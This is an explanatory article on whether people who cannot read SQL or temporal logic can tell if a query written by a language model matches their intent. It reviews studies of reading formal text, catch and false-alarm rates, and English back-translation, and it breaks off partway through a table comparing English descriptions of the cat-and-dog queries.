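# Can people who do not know a query language tell whether a generated query matches what they meant?

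## What it means to check a query against an intention

A query language is a notation for asking questions of stored data, in which every well-formed question has one exact meaning that a computer can carry out. Most databases use SQL (Structured Query Language), but most people who need information from a database cannot write it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, cites industry figures showing that about two in three workers worldwide have access to business intelligence tools, while only 21% are confident in their ability to work with data.

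Language models now do much of the query writing. A person types a question in ordinary English, a program turns it into SQL, and the database runs the SQL and returns an answer, often with the SQL beside it and a button to confirm. The person then has to judge whether the SQL matches what they meant, which is hard for someone who cannot read SQL. To help, researchers have tried showing the SQL anyway, translating it back into English, walking through it step by step, and running it on a small example and asking whether the answer looks right. Spreadsheet formulas and program code written by AI raise the same problem.

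### Tables, schemas and parsers

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table records one thing, and each column holds one property of it. Take a database of students and their pets, with three tables:

| Table | Some of its columns | What one row records |
|---|---|---|
| student | stuid, fname, lname, age | one student |
| pets | petid, pettype, pet_age, weight | one animal |
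| has_pet | stuid, petid | that this student owns this animal |

The schema is the list of tables and columns and how they connect. Here the tables connect through two identifying numbers, stuid and petid. The third table contains only these two numbers, and without it nobody could tell who owns which pet.

A formal query is a question written in a language with exact, machine-executable meaning. A short one in SQL looks like this:

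```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM pets WHERE weight > 10
```

`FROM` picks the table, `WHERE` keeps the rows that meet a condition, and `COUNT(*)` counts what remains. In English: how many pets weigh more than 10? (Ten what, the query does not specify. The column holds bare numbers, and somebody once decided on the unit.)

A semantic parser is a program, now usually a language model, that translates an ordinary-language question into a formal query. When the query is in SQL, the task is called text-to-SQL. Dave and colleagues define the parser's output as the most probable query given the words of the question and the schema, but for the output to be correct, they require the result to match what the person wanted to ask. The parser has to infer this intent because it isn't one of the inputs, and only the person who asked can confirm that the inference is right.

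The inference is often good. On BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 question-and-query pairs over 95 real databases, the strongest published test result in the survey is 81.67%, so close to one answer in five was still scored as wrong.

### Two queries for one question

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong et al., 2022) discusses a seemingly simple question: "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." Here is one way to write it in SQL.

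```sql
SELECT fname FROM student
  JOIN has_pet USING (stuid)
  JOIN pets USING (petid)
  WHERE pettype = 'cat'
INTERSECT
SELECT fname FROM student
  JOIN has_pet USING (stuid)
  JOIN pets USING (petid)
  WHERE pettype = 'dog'
```

Each `JOIN` matches up rows from two tables, so that every student stands next to his or her animals. The top half then produces the first names of cat owners, the bottom half produces the first names of dog owners, and `INTERSECT` keeps whatever occurs in both lists. Compare this version:

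```sql
SELECT fname FROM student
WHERE stuid IN (SELECT stuid FROM has_pet
                JOIN pets USING (petid)
                WHERE pettype = 'cat')
  AND stuid IN (SELECT stuid FROM has_pet
                JOIN pets USING (petid)
                WHERE pettype = 'dog')
```

The second query is correct and the first is wrong. The first returns any first name that appears among both the cat owners and the dog owners, but the question was about students who own both. In a school where no two students share a first name, the two queries return the same list, so someone could rely on the wrong one for years without noticing. But if Alice Jones has only a cat and Alice Smith has only a dog, the first query returns "Alice" even though neither of them owns both.

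Human experts make this mistake too. The name-matching version is the reference answer in Spider, a public benchmark of about 10,000 questions that much text-to-SQL research relies on. Zhong and colleagues say that even experts find the fault hard to spot, and they corrected 61 of the 240 expert-written annotations they reviewed. Spider also contains simpler mistakes. Its reference query for the weight of the youngest dog sorts all the pets by age and returns the weight of the first one, whether or not it is a dog.

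### Errors that a machine can notice, and errors that it cannot

Some generated queries fail to run because the parser has used a column that doesn't exist or misplaced a bracket. The database then returns an error message, and the software can try again without involving the user.

Other queries run but return something obviously odd, such as an average age of 900 or an empty list where there must be entries. A person who knows the subject notices this even without knowing SQL. Programs can also detect many of these errors. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audits a commercial system that runs such checks on every answer. The system looks for tables that do not exist, joins between columns whose values barely overlap, and placeholder codes such as -1 that are treated as measurements in the results.

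That leaves the plausible wrong query, which runs without error and returns a reasonable-looking answer to a different question. Venkat and Anjali give an example modelled on cases from practice. Someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The query correctly counts the rows whose location column names that state, and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the prefix of each site's identifier.

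Whether 2 looks plausible depends on who is looking. A safety officer who has visited dozens of those sites would know it was wrong, but a new analyst would accept it. A non-expert here is anyone who cannot read or write the formal language, and what else they know can matter a lot. But the safety officer's knowledge helps only when the wrong answer is far enough off. The officer would probably have accepted an answer of 190.

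Software can deal with many other errors, but this kind needs a human judge because the query, the schema and the data can look the same whether or not the query matches what the asker meant. Software can estimate that match indirectly. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer each question five times and counted how many of the five results agreed with the one displayed. On Spider, this agreement ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging it with a language model's estimate of how likely the answer was to be right raised the figure to about 84%. This helps identify which answers to check again. It does not help when the model misinterprets the question the same way all five times, and more sampling cannot recover a definition that is in neither the question nor the data.

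### When the asker has not decided yet

People's intentions are often incomplete, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. Zhong and colleagues mention a database with two students named Kyle. Someone who asks it about Kyle may well not know that there are two, in which case there is no fact yet about which one they meant. If they see an unexpected second row in the answer, they learn that there are two and then have to decide which one they mean.

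The cat-and-dog question also has this kind of gap. If two students called Alice each own a cat and a dog, the correct query above lists "Alice" twice, but another correct query could remove duplicates and list the name once. The English wording fits both queries, and most people would not have thought about the difference until they saw the list.

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages*, distinguish the ways a request can leave things open. The speaker may have a definite outcome in mind and trust the listener to work it out from context, or may delegate the details to the listener's judgement. Some speakers are indifferent, for example to the order in which the names come out. Others have what the paper calls latent preferences, where they have no conscious view at first but discover on seeing a result that they do care.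 Formal languages mostly do not allow this looseness. Every relevant detail must have a value, so translating the request into SQL involves choices that the speaker never made.

Writing a more careful question helps only up to a point. Wagner and colleagues prove that, beyond some level of required precision, describing the wanted result in ordinary language takes more words than writing it formally. Their proof assumes that shorter descriptions are better and uses an idealised model of communication. Formal wording is little use to non-experts, who cannot write it themselves and so have to check a query that somebody or something else wrote. The imprecision of ordinary questions also makes a mismatch harder to interpret, since a person who objects to a query may have been misread by the parser or may equally have only just decided what they wanted.

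Checking a query against an intention also matters for AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how probable an answer is instead of pursuing goals in the world. Its queries would be logical statements in either natural or formal language, and when an instruction has several plausible readings, the system is meant to weigh the risk across all of them. A more recent version of the idea, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), uses true-or-false statements in natural language, including mathematics and code. It requires a wide pattern of evidence to anchor their intended meaning, because the wording alone cannot. Neither version makes safety depend on users reading logic. But when people do use a formal statement to specify a question to an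 AI system, it gives them control only if they can tell which question they have specified.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

A researcher can measure how well people check queries by showing them a mix of correct and wrong ones and recording which they accept. The two important measures are the catch rate, which is the share of wrong queries that people reject, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct queries that they reject. Many studies report overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, either alongside these rates or alone, but it can be very misleading.

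The parser that Zhong and colleagues started from got 59% of its queries right. Two hypothetical people, Ann and Ben, each check 100 queries from a parser of that quality. Ann accepts every query without looking at it, while Ben tries to judge whether each one is right.

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 59 correct queries | Ann 59, Ben 39 | Ann 0, Ben 20 (false alarms) |
| 41 wrong queries | Ann 41, Ben 21 (missed errors) | Ann 0, Ben 20 (catches) |

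Ann and Ben each give the right verdict 59 times (39 + 20 for Ben). Their overall accuracy is therefore the same, although Ben has a catch rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 34%, and Ann scores zero on both. Because Ann accepts every query, her accuracy always equals the parser's.

The general relation is simple. Write *p* for the parser's accuracy, *C* for the catch rate and *F* for the false alarm rate. Then

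accuracy = *p*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*C*

and checking beats blind acceptance only if (1 − *p*)*C* is larger than *pF*. With *p* at 59%, the catch rate has to be about one and a half times the false alarm rate. Better parsers make this far harder. In Venkat and Anjali's test on Spider, 92.6% of the answers were right, and at that level the catch rate has to be more than twelve times the false alarm rate. A person who caught half of all the wrong answers, which would be quite an achievement, would fall behind Ann on accuracy as soon as they rejected more than 4% of the correct ones. That person may still be the one to hire. A missed error can end up in a budget, while a false alarm may cost ten minutes, and overall accuracy counts them the same.

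False alarm rates can be high in practice, at least for automatic checkers. Venkat and Anjali audited a confidence score that, in its original design, withheld 49.0% of the correct answers on Spider. After they rebuilt it around agreement, it withheld 8.8%.

Both rates presuppose an answer key. Researchers usually treat the benchmark's reference query as correct and compare its results with those of the generated query. Venkat and Anjali found that on BIRD this rule passed only 54.2% of the system's answers. Some of the failures were harmless differences of form, such as names where the key had identification numbers, and sometimes the reference SQL was wrong. They used another language model to grade the answers instead. Two people working independently agreed with its labels on all ten Spider answers they checked, but that is a small sample. A bad key can also distort a study of human checking.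 In the cat-and-dog question, a participant who rejected Spider's reference query because it matches names instead of students would be counted as raising a false alarm.

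## Reading the formal text directly

The most obvious way to check a generated query is to read it, and a person who can read SQL can in principle find any mistake in it. Experiments can measure how often people actually do. Trained readers are the best place to start, because if professional programmers miss half the errors in a few lines of code, there is little reason to expect someone who has never learned the language to do better.

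### Programmers judging a single assertion

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. A postcondition is an assertion about the result of a function. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, a postcondition might require each number in the result to be at least as large as the one before it. Language models can write postconditions from an English description, and somebody then has to check them, as with a generated query.

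In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) measured how well 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, could judge postconditions written by a language model. In each task, participants saw a short function, an English description of what it should do, and a postcondition. They had to assume that the function was correct, decide whether the postcondition described its behaviour correctly, and report their confidence.

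The material covered 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it would raise an error on at least one correct result. Each postcondition came in five versions, one without a comment and four with different kinds of English comment. An exact comment was equivalent to the postcondition, an over-specified comment was stricter, an under-specified comment was looser, and an incorrect comment was stricter in some cases and looser in others.

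Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold and reports whether any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. A model wrote a one-line postcondition for it. Spelled out as a loop, with `ret` for the function's answer (True or False), it amounts to this:

```python
close_pair = False
for i in numbers:
    for j in numbers:
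        if i != j:
            if abs(i - j) < threshold:
                close_pair = True
assert close_pair or not ret
```

The assertion passes if the answer is False or if some pair of numbers `i` and `j` differs by less than the threshold. Both `i` and `j` run through the whole list, so at some point they are the same entry. An entry differs from itself by zero, so without a safeguard every list would seem to contain a close pair. The line `if i != j` looks like that safeguard.

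But `i` and `j` stand for the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list. Take the list 2, 2, 5 and a threshold of 1. The two 2s are zero apart, so the right answer is True. The assertion skips this pair because 2 equals 2, and the only other pairs are 2 and 5, which are 3 apart. It therefore stops the program with an error, although the function was right. This never happens on lists without repeated numbers. The cat-and-dog query had a similar fault. It compared first names instead of students, so it could go wrong only when two students shared a first name.

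The assertion also has a gap, because it passes whenever the function returns False, whatever the numbers are. A function that always returned False would therefore never fail the check. Kaufman and colleagues treat this gap as a matter of completeness, which participants rated separately.

### Half of the errors got through

The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions as correct, so their false alarm rate was 26.1%. They recognised only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect (their catch rate).

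These programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect postconditions and about a quarter of the correct ones. Someone tossing a coin would have rejected about half of each, so the programmers could tell correct from incorrect to some extent, though they leaned towards accepting.

With these two rates, checking gives more right verdicts than accepting everything only if fewer than about 65% of the postconditions are correct. If 92.6% were correct, the share Venkat and Anjali measured for answers on Spider, a checker would give the right verdict about 72% of the time. This calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same. Half of the postconditions in the experiment were wrong, and people who know that errors are rare would probably reject fewer postconditions, both right and wrong ones.

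Participants' confidence did not indicate whether their verdicts were right. Average confidence ratings were between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or the participant judged it correctly. Time spent was a slightly better indicator. Participants who wrongly accepted an incorrect postcondition took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123 seconds. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions made people more accurate.

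The averages hide large differences between functions. For a follow-up study, Kaufman and colleagues picked out functions with especially large or small gaps between the two kinds of postcondition. Here are four of them, with their figures converted into acceptance rates:

| Function | Accepted the correct postcondition | Accepted the incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| `common` (elements shared by two lists) | 92% | 90% |
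| `has_close_elements` (the threshold example) | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` (matching brackets) | 18% | 18% |
| `any_int` (a condition on three integers) | 82% | 25% |

In the top three rows, participants' verdicts barely depended on whether the postcondition was correct. They accepted nearly every postcondition for `common` and rejected nearly every one for `match_parens`. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen verdicts, so the exact values mean little. Still, the table suggests that people were often reacting to how the code looked, and that correct and incorrect versions of the same condition can look equally good or bad.

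The exception, `any_int`, helps explain the other results. Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning on five functions, and on this one they could check the requirements one by one. The description asks for integers and the incorrect postcondition never mentions them, so the omission is easy to spot this way. This method works much less well when every requirement has a matching piece of code but one piece is subtly wrong. The incorrect postcondition for `common` has code for both "in both lists" and "sorted", but it is wrong because it keeps duplicates from one of the lists.

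A concrete example would expose such a fault, but people mostly looked for one when they already had doubts. The ten programmers judged a postcondition to be wrong 29 times, and in 18 of these cases they worked through an input on which it failed. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected the postcondition for another reason and used the input to confirm it. `if i != j` doesn't make a reader suspicious, because it looks like a precaution.

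### English comments beside the code

Before the experiment, Kaufman and colleagues registered the hypothesis that comments would help. Comments made no significant difference overall, and even exact comments did not significantly raise accuracy. Participants spent longer on tasks with an exact comment (about 115 seconds, against 94 with no comment), so they seem to have read the comments.

The odds of a right verdict were 0.58 times as high with an under-specified comment as with an exact one (p = 0.037). Someone who is right two times out of three with an exact comment would drop to about 54% with an under-specified one. Compared with no comment, under-specified comments raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25. Accuracy was 54.3% with them and 62.7% without a comment, though the paper calls this difference anecdotal.

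This evidence is weaker than the evidence on missed errors. A p-value of 0.037 is weak support when an experiment compares several kinds of comment, and the paper reports a significant drop only for the under-specified kind. Omissions could plausibly be especially harmful, though, because a reader may notice that a false statement conflicts with the code but has nothing to compare when the comment leaves out a condition.

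These numbers may not apply unchanged to databases. The functions were short textbook exercises, and the postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, though that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to see. The participants also had a written description of the intended behaviour and a working implementation to help them, which a database user usually lacks.

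### Analysts who can read SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied people reading SQL under conditions closer to ordinary work. They recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and gave them 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Ten participants used SQL-LLM, the paper's name for a commercial tool built on GPT-4o. The tool turned their questions into SQL and displayed it for them to edit before running. The other ten wrote SQL by hand for the same databases in Snowflake, a commercial data platform.

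| | Generated SQL | Handwritten SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Final answers that were correct | 46% | 64% |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The paper's preferred statistical model estimates a time saving of 31%. The difference in accuracy is large but uncertain (p = 0.08), with a confidence interval from 39 percentage points worse with the tool to 2 points better. Part of this difference comes from one participant, for whom the tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that session, accuracy was 50% with the tool and 64% without it.

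More than half of the wrong answers in each group came from plausible wrong queries. One of the questions was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query with this kind of condition:

```sql
WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'
```

The percent signs allow any text before and after "Adam", so the condition also matches Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams. The query returned 39, but the right answer was 21. All four participants had a background in SQL, where the percent sign is basic knowledge. A list of the names would probably have made the mistake obvious, but a count of 39 looks as plausible as 21.

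Eleven of the recordings had usable sound, so Ipeirotis and Zheng could compare what people said with how well they did. When users of the tool voiced satisfaction at some point during a task, their final answer was right 57% of the time, against 38% when they did not. These recordings covered only four tool users, so the difference could easily be chance. People who wrote their own SQL were right 65% of the time when they voiced satisfaction and 67% when they did not, so writing the query themselves apparently made them no better at knowing whether it was right.

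The experiment cannot show how many errors people catch by reading, because Ipeirotis and Zheng planted no wrong queries and the system did not record the SQL that the model first proposed. The 46% therefore combines the model's mistakes with whatever the users repaired, missed or broke. Each question also came with a hint naming the relevant columns and operators, which made the questions much less ambiguous than real ones. Participants received a flat fee of $100, so they had little reason to check an answer twice.

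Ipeirotis and Zheng later redid the whole analysis from the raw data because they could not trace several figures in the first version of the paper, including those on accuracy. The accuracy comparison is reversed in the revised version, so anyone who cites the first version is citing the opposite result.

### Formulas about time

SQL and Python at least look familiar to most people who work with computers. Engineers who design robots and safety-critical software often use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what must happen over time. The basic version, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats time as a series of steps. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if":

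| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x holds at every step from now on |
| F(x) | x holds at some step, now or later |
| X(x) | x holds at the next step |
| x U y | y holds at some step, and x holds at every step until then |

People often make mistakes with linear temporal logic (LTL), even though there is not much to learn. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and an audience with some knowledge of the subject did not notice. They then surveyed university students who had taken a course that covered LTL, and researchers who had used it.

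In LTL, the formula Red U Green means that a red light stays on until a green light comes on, and that green has to come on eventually. Many participants thought the formula allowed green never to come on. That would be a fair reading in everyday English, since "wait here until I call" does not guarantee a call. Half of the 57 students in one round of the survey showed this misunderstanding when they translated formulas into English, and so did nine of the eleven students in a later round who explained their reasoning aloud. Two of the 29 researchers made the same mistake. The formula also allows red to stay on after green comes on, but other participants believed that red had to go off.

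People also read an "always" into formulas that do not contain one. The formula R => X(X(X(R))) means that if red is on at the first step, it is on again three steps later. Four researchers and four of the eleven students took it to mean that whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later. The formula would need a G around it to mean that.

In these two rounds, 23% and 24% of the students' translations from LTL into English were wrong, as were 15% of the researchers'. Translating English into LTL was much harder. The students got 47% wrong in both rounds, and the researchers got 28% wrong. This is encouraging for having a machine write the formula and a person check it, because the person then does the easier part.

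Unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the mistakes, because the students in these rounds used a notation with English words such as `always`, `eventually` and `until` instead of single letters. The words may even have made some mistakes more likely, because students could read them with their everyday meanings. The notation originally used `after` for "at the next step", but the course later renamed it `next_state` because people had misunderstood it.

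### Checking the rules for a robot

Understanding what a formula means is only part of checking it. A person also has to work out whether it rules out everything they want to rule out. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL to measured quantities and clock times. They quote the following formula from earlier research as a simple case. Here it has plain letters for its three parts and words for the logical signs:

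```
(A and B) or (not A and C)

A = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
B = G[473,490] (v_y >= 3.31)
C = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)
```

The numbers in square brackets are periods of time. Part A means that z stays below 1.69 throughout 470 to 491. If it does, part B requires v_y to be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, part C requires y to be below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491.

This English version is accurate, but it's still hard to tell whether the rule is good. To judge that, you'd have to know what z, v_y and y measure and think of everything the rule permits. Suppose z rises above 1.69 for a single moment, at time 491. Part A is then false, and the requirement on v_y, which covered the whole period up to 490, no longer applies. The designer may or may not have wanted that, but a reader could go over the formula several times without thinking of it.

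Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules in STL for the blue team. Participants judged whether every plan that followed the rules would win the game for blue. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that the rules allowed a plan by which blue would lose. Each participant judged 30 cases after an introduction with practice questions. Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and proving how systems behave.

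On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the sets of rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants judged most valid rules correctly but misjudged most of the invalid ones, which allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop looking once they find one winning plan. That isn't enough to show that the rules are valid, because every plan they permit must win. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, and found signs of the same weakness on sequences that did not.

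People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and their scores varied widely. They were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

How the rules were presented made no detectable difference to accuracy. Each case showed the raw formula, a decision tree, or the formula with its symbols translated into English and laid out in indented lines. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but they did not do significantly better with it.

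Real systems would be harder still. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". But the participants were new to the task and might well improve with practice, and even experts in formal methods rarely check rules by hand in this way. Researchers had clearly been claiming too much. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as something people can interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

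In a later experiment from the same laboratory, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people put more effort into their answers. They used a simpler game, in which a blue agent has to reach a goal within 30 steps without going too close to the red players. The 55 participants had only two answers to choose from, "valid" and "invalid", but some also had to justify their choice by drawing routes on the map. Before answering "valid", they had to draw three routes that followed the rules and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that followed the rules and lost. Software told one group whether their routes followed the rules.

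| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% |
| Routes without feedback | 66% |
| Routes with feedback | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the overall average of 65% is not comparable with the 45% in the earlier experiment because this one offered only two answers. The exercise may have failed because three winning routes do not prove that the rules are good. Someone who already believes that the rules are valid can draw three easy wins and miss a losing route, which would prove that the rules are bad.

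### Diagrams instead of text

People who struggle with query text might do better with a diagram. QueryVis, a tool from 2020, draws the tables, joins and filters of an SQL query as a diagram. In the original experiment, as summarised by Ipeirotis and Zheng, people interpreted queries about 20% faster with the diagrams than with SQL text, and there was weaker evidence that they made fewer errors. SQLVis is a similar tool for students learning SQL.

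Faster reading helps, especially with complicated queries, but checking a query takes more than interpreting it correctly. From a diagram of the faulty cat-and-dog query, a reader could see that the two halves are matched by first name. They would still have to realise that two students can have the same first name, which the diagram would not show.

The tool ltl2timeline draws a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) as a timeline. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) recommend it to developers who need to check generated formulas but have no training in formal methods. They had six language models translate 15 written requirements into LTL, five times each, and judged the results by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time on average.

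One requirement caused far more trouble than its length would suggest. It said that manual override is allowed except under two special conditions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. GPT-5 mini produced this one:

```
G((a & !e & !h) -> Xp)
```

Here `a` means an automatic mode is on, `e` and `h` are the two special conditions, and `p` means manual override is permitted. The exclamation mark means "not". So whenever the automatic mode is on and neither special condition applies, manual override must be permitted at the next step.

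This sounds like the requirement, but the prohibition is missing. If one of the special conditions applies, the "if" part of the formula is false. A rule of the form "if A then B" counts as satisfied whenever A is false, so the system could permit manual override in exactly the situations where the requirement forbids it, without violating the formula. A sign reading "open on weekdays" has the same weakness if the owner meant that the shop is closed at weekends.

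It is not clear that a timeline would help with this, because an accurate drawing of the formula shows only what the formula contains, and the mistake is an omission. A reader might notice the gap by asking what happens while a special condition applies, but they could ask the same question about the text. Newcomb and Ochoa describe the drawings as a promising aid but do not test them on users.

### Readers without the training

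None of these experiments asked people who don't know SQL to read it. The programmers knew Python, and the analysts in the study by Ipeirotis and Zheng knew SQL. Siu and colleagues included many people with no background in formal methods, but the task was unusual and difficult.

Showing people a query they cannot read probably does not protect them from plausible wrong queries. Trained readers miss many errors, and there is no reason to think that untrained readers would catch more from the text alone. Non-experts could still do better than the 49% catch rate on other kinds of errors, because the wrong postconditions in that experiment were all plausible ones produced by a model, and many real errors are cruder. Most untrained people can probably understand a short condition such as `WHERE weight > 10`. Knowing the data also helps, as with the safety officer who has visited the sites.

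The results also cast doubt on the idea that notation is the main obstacle. The programmers could read every symbol, and the participants in the robot experiment did no better when the symbols were put into English. Both groups often failed to think of the case in which the text and the intention differ, such as a repeated number or a plan that follows the rules but loses. Someone who cannot read the language has this problem too, in addition to not understanding the words.

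Partial understanding may carry its own risk. A person who does not know SQL will recognise the name "Adam" in the query about authors and may well take it as a sign that the query is right. The percent signs on either side of the name make the answer wrong, but they will probably mean nothing to that person.

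## Translating the query back into English

A person who cannot read SQL can usually read an English description of a query. In back-translation, the software turns the person's question into a query, then describes the query in English so that the person can compare the description with the question. In *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too*, Ioannidis and Simitsis (2009) proposed this as a way to verify queries. For decades before that, researchers had worked mainly on translating English into queries.

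They wanted the description to be accurate, quick to understand, and unambiguous. Their opening example is accurate but somewhat ambiguous. The query compares employees' salaries with those of their department managers, and the description is "Find the names of employees who make more than their managers". In a company where most people report to a team leader, many readers would take "their managers" to mean the team leaders. They would approve the query and get a list based on the department managers' salaries instead.

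### Templates for the parts of a query

The most direct method is to write a phrase for every part of the database in advance and then string together the phrases for the parts that a query uses. Koutrika, Simitsis and Ioannidis (2010), in *Explaining Structured Queries in Natural Language*, do this in four steps:

1. A designer labels the tables, columns and connections. The connection from students to pets might get the label "own", and an equals sign becomes "is".
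2. Given a query, the program finds the tables it uses and picks one as the subject, preferably one near the middle of the connections.
3. Starting from the subject, the program follows the connections and collects phrases for the columns to show, the links between tables, and the conditions.
4. It puts the phrases into a fixed frame: "Find ... for .... Return results only for ...."

With suitable labels, the top half of the faulty cat-and-dog query becomes "Find the first name of students for students that own pets. Return results only for pets whose type is cat."

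The English description sounds unnatural, but it is reliable because the program always produces the same description for the same query and gives every condition its own phrase. However, if the designer labels a connection wrongly, the mistake appears in every description that uses that connection.

Designers can also write longer phrases that cover several tables at once, which sound better but are more likely to misdescribe the query. In the main example from Koutrika and colleagues, a query about a university lists students beside instructors. In the smoothest description, the students have "been in classes of" these instructors, but the query connects them only through the course, so it can also list a student beside someone who taught the same course in a different year. A plainer description, in which instructors teach the courses and students take them, avoids this mistake.

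Koutrika and colleagues asked a few SQL experts to rate descriptions of this kind and to reconstruct the SQL from them. The literal, clause-by-clause text was best for recovering the query. The longer phrases made the meaning easier to grasp but the joins harder to find. Ratings were lower for larger queries, even when other experts had written the descriptions by hand.

The method later became a working system, which Kokkalis, Vagenas and colleagues demonstrated in *Logos*. According to DARELab, the research group that hosts Logos, the system has default labels that work for any database, and an expert can add better ones.

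### Rules and simplified languages

Another method simplifies the query before describing it. A program rewrites the SQL in an intermediate language closer to English, such as NatSQL, and then applies a rule to turn each construct into a phrase. *Natural SQL* (2021) introduced NatSQL for the opposite task, to help parsers translate questions into SQL. *NLI4DB* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a survey of database interfaces, describes it as keeping SQL's core functions, and *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (2024) notes that it drops uncommon operators and keywords.

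The description is faithful if the simplified query means the same as the original and the rules phrase every construct correctly. Developers can test both, because the rules are fixed. But the English cannot contain a distinction that the simplified language has no way to write. Here is a line in an invented language of this sort (it is not NatSQL):

```
student.fname WHERE pet is 'cat' AND pet is 'dog'
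```

Shortening either cat-and-dog query could produce this same line. The rules would then correctly translate the line as "the first names of students who have a cat and a dog", but the shortening would already have removed the difference between matching names and matching students.

Rules can also translate the SQL itself into English. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets users correct a query by editing its rule-based description. *SQLucid* (2024) adopts the same method of description because fixed rules make the translation predictable and accurate.

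Rules do badly when the structure of a query gives little hint of its purpose. Ioannidis and Simitsis give an example from a film database, where a query groups films by actor and keeps the groups that meet this condition:

```sql
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT m.year) = 1
```

A rule-based translation of a query about an actor's films would read something like "the number of different years is 1", whereas a person would say that all of the films came out in the same year. Ioannidis and Simitsis put such queries in a category they call "impossible", because a program would have to recognise what the count is for.

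### Descriptions written by a language model

Language models are good at this kind of recognition, and they need neither labels nor rules. *Skeletons Matter* (2025) uses a typical prompt, which gives the model the schema and an SQL query and asks for a corresponding question that is "readable, natural and meaningful". Another prompt asks a model to check whether the question and the query match. The paper uses these prompts to produce training data for parsers, but an interface could describe queries to its users in the same way.

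The English description may not match the query. The model may leave out a condition because the sentence reads better without it, or describe the query people usually write instead of the one it was given. It may also describe the same query differently the next time.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest measurement comes from *SQL-Exchange* (2025), in which models adapted existing queries to new databases and wrote a question to go with each. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged that the question matched the SQL in 82–90% of cases when Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote both, and in 54–76% when GPT-4o mini did, depending on the dataset.

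These figures are rough. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 85% of a sample of 134 pairs, so its errors were about as common as the mismatches it found for the better model. Each model also produced the query and the question together, which is a different task from describing a finished query. Newer models would probably do better, but an interface that described even one query in twenty wrongly would be a problem for people who have no other way to check the query.

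Some researchers have experts rate the descriptions instead. For *SQL-Commenter* (2026), six SQL experts rated model-written comments on 300 queries, scoring correctness and completeness separately on a scale of 1 to 4. Separate scores are useful because a comment can be accurate and still leave out a filter. Omissions of this kind also seemed to be what misled the programmers who judged assertions. But readers can't tell from an average rating what share of the comments would have misled a user.

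### The cat-and-dog queries in English

Suppose that the software can describe queries perfectly. The cat-and-dog question shows how much that would help. These are possible descriptions of the two queries, beside the question itself:

| | English |
|---|---|
| The question | Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets. |
| Wrong query, literally | List the first names of students who have a cat. List the first names of students who have a dog. Keep the first names that are on both lists. |
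| Wrong query, more naturally | Find the first names that appear both among students with cats and among students with dogs. |
| Correct query, literally | Find the students whose ID is among those of the cat owners and also among those of the dog owners. Give their first names. |
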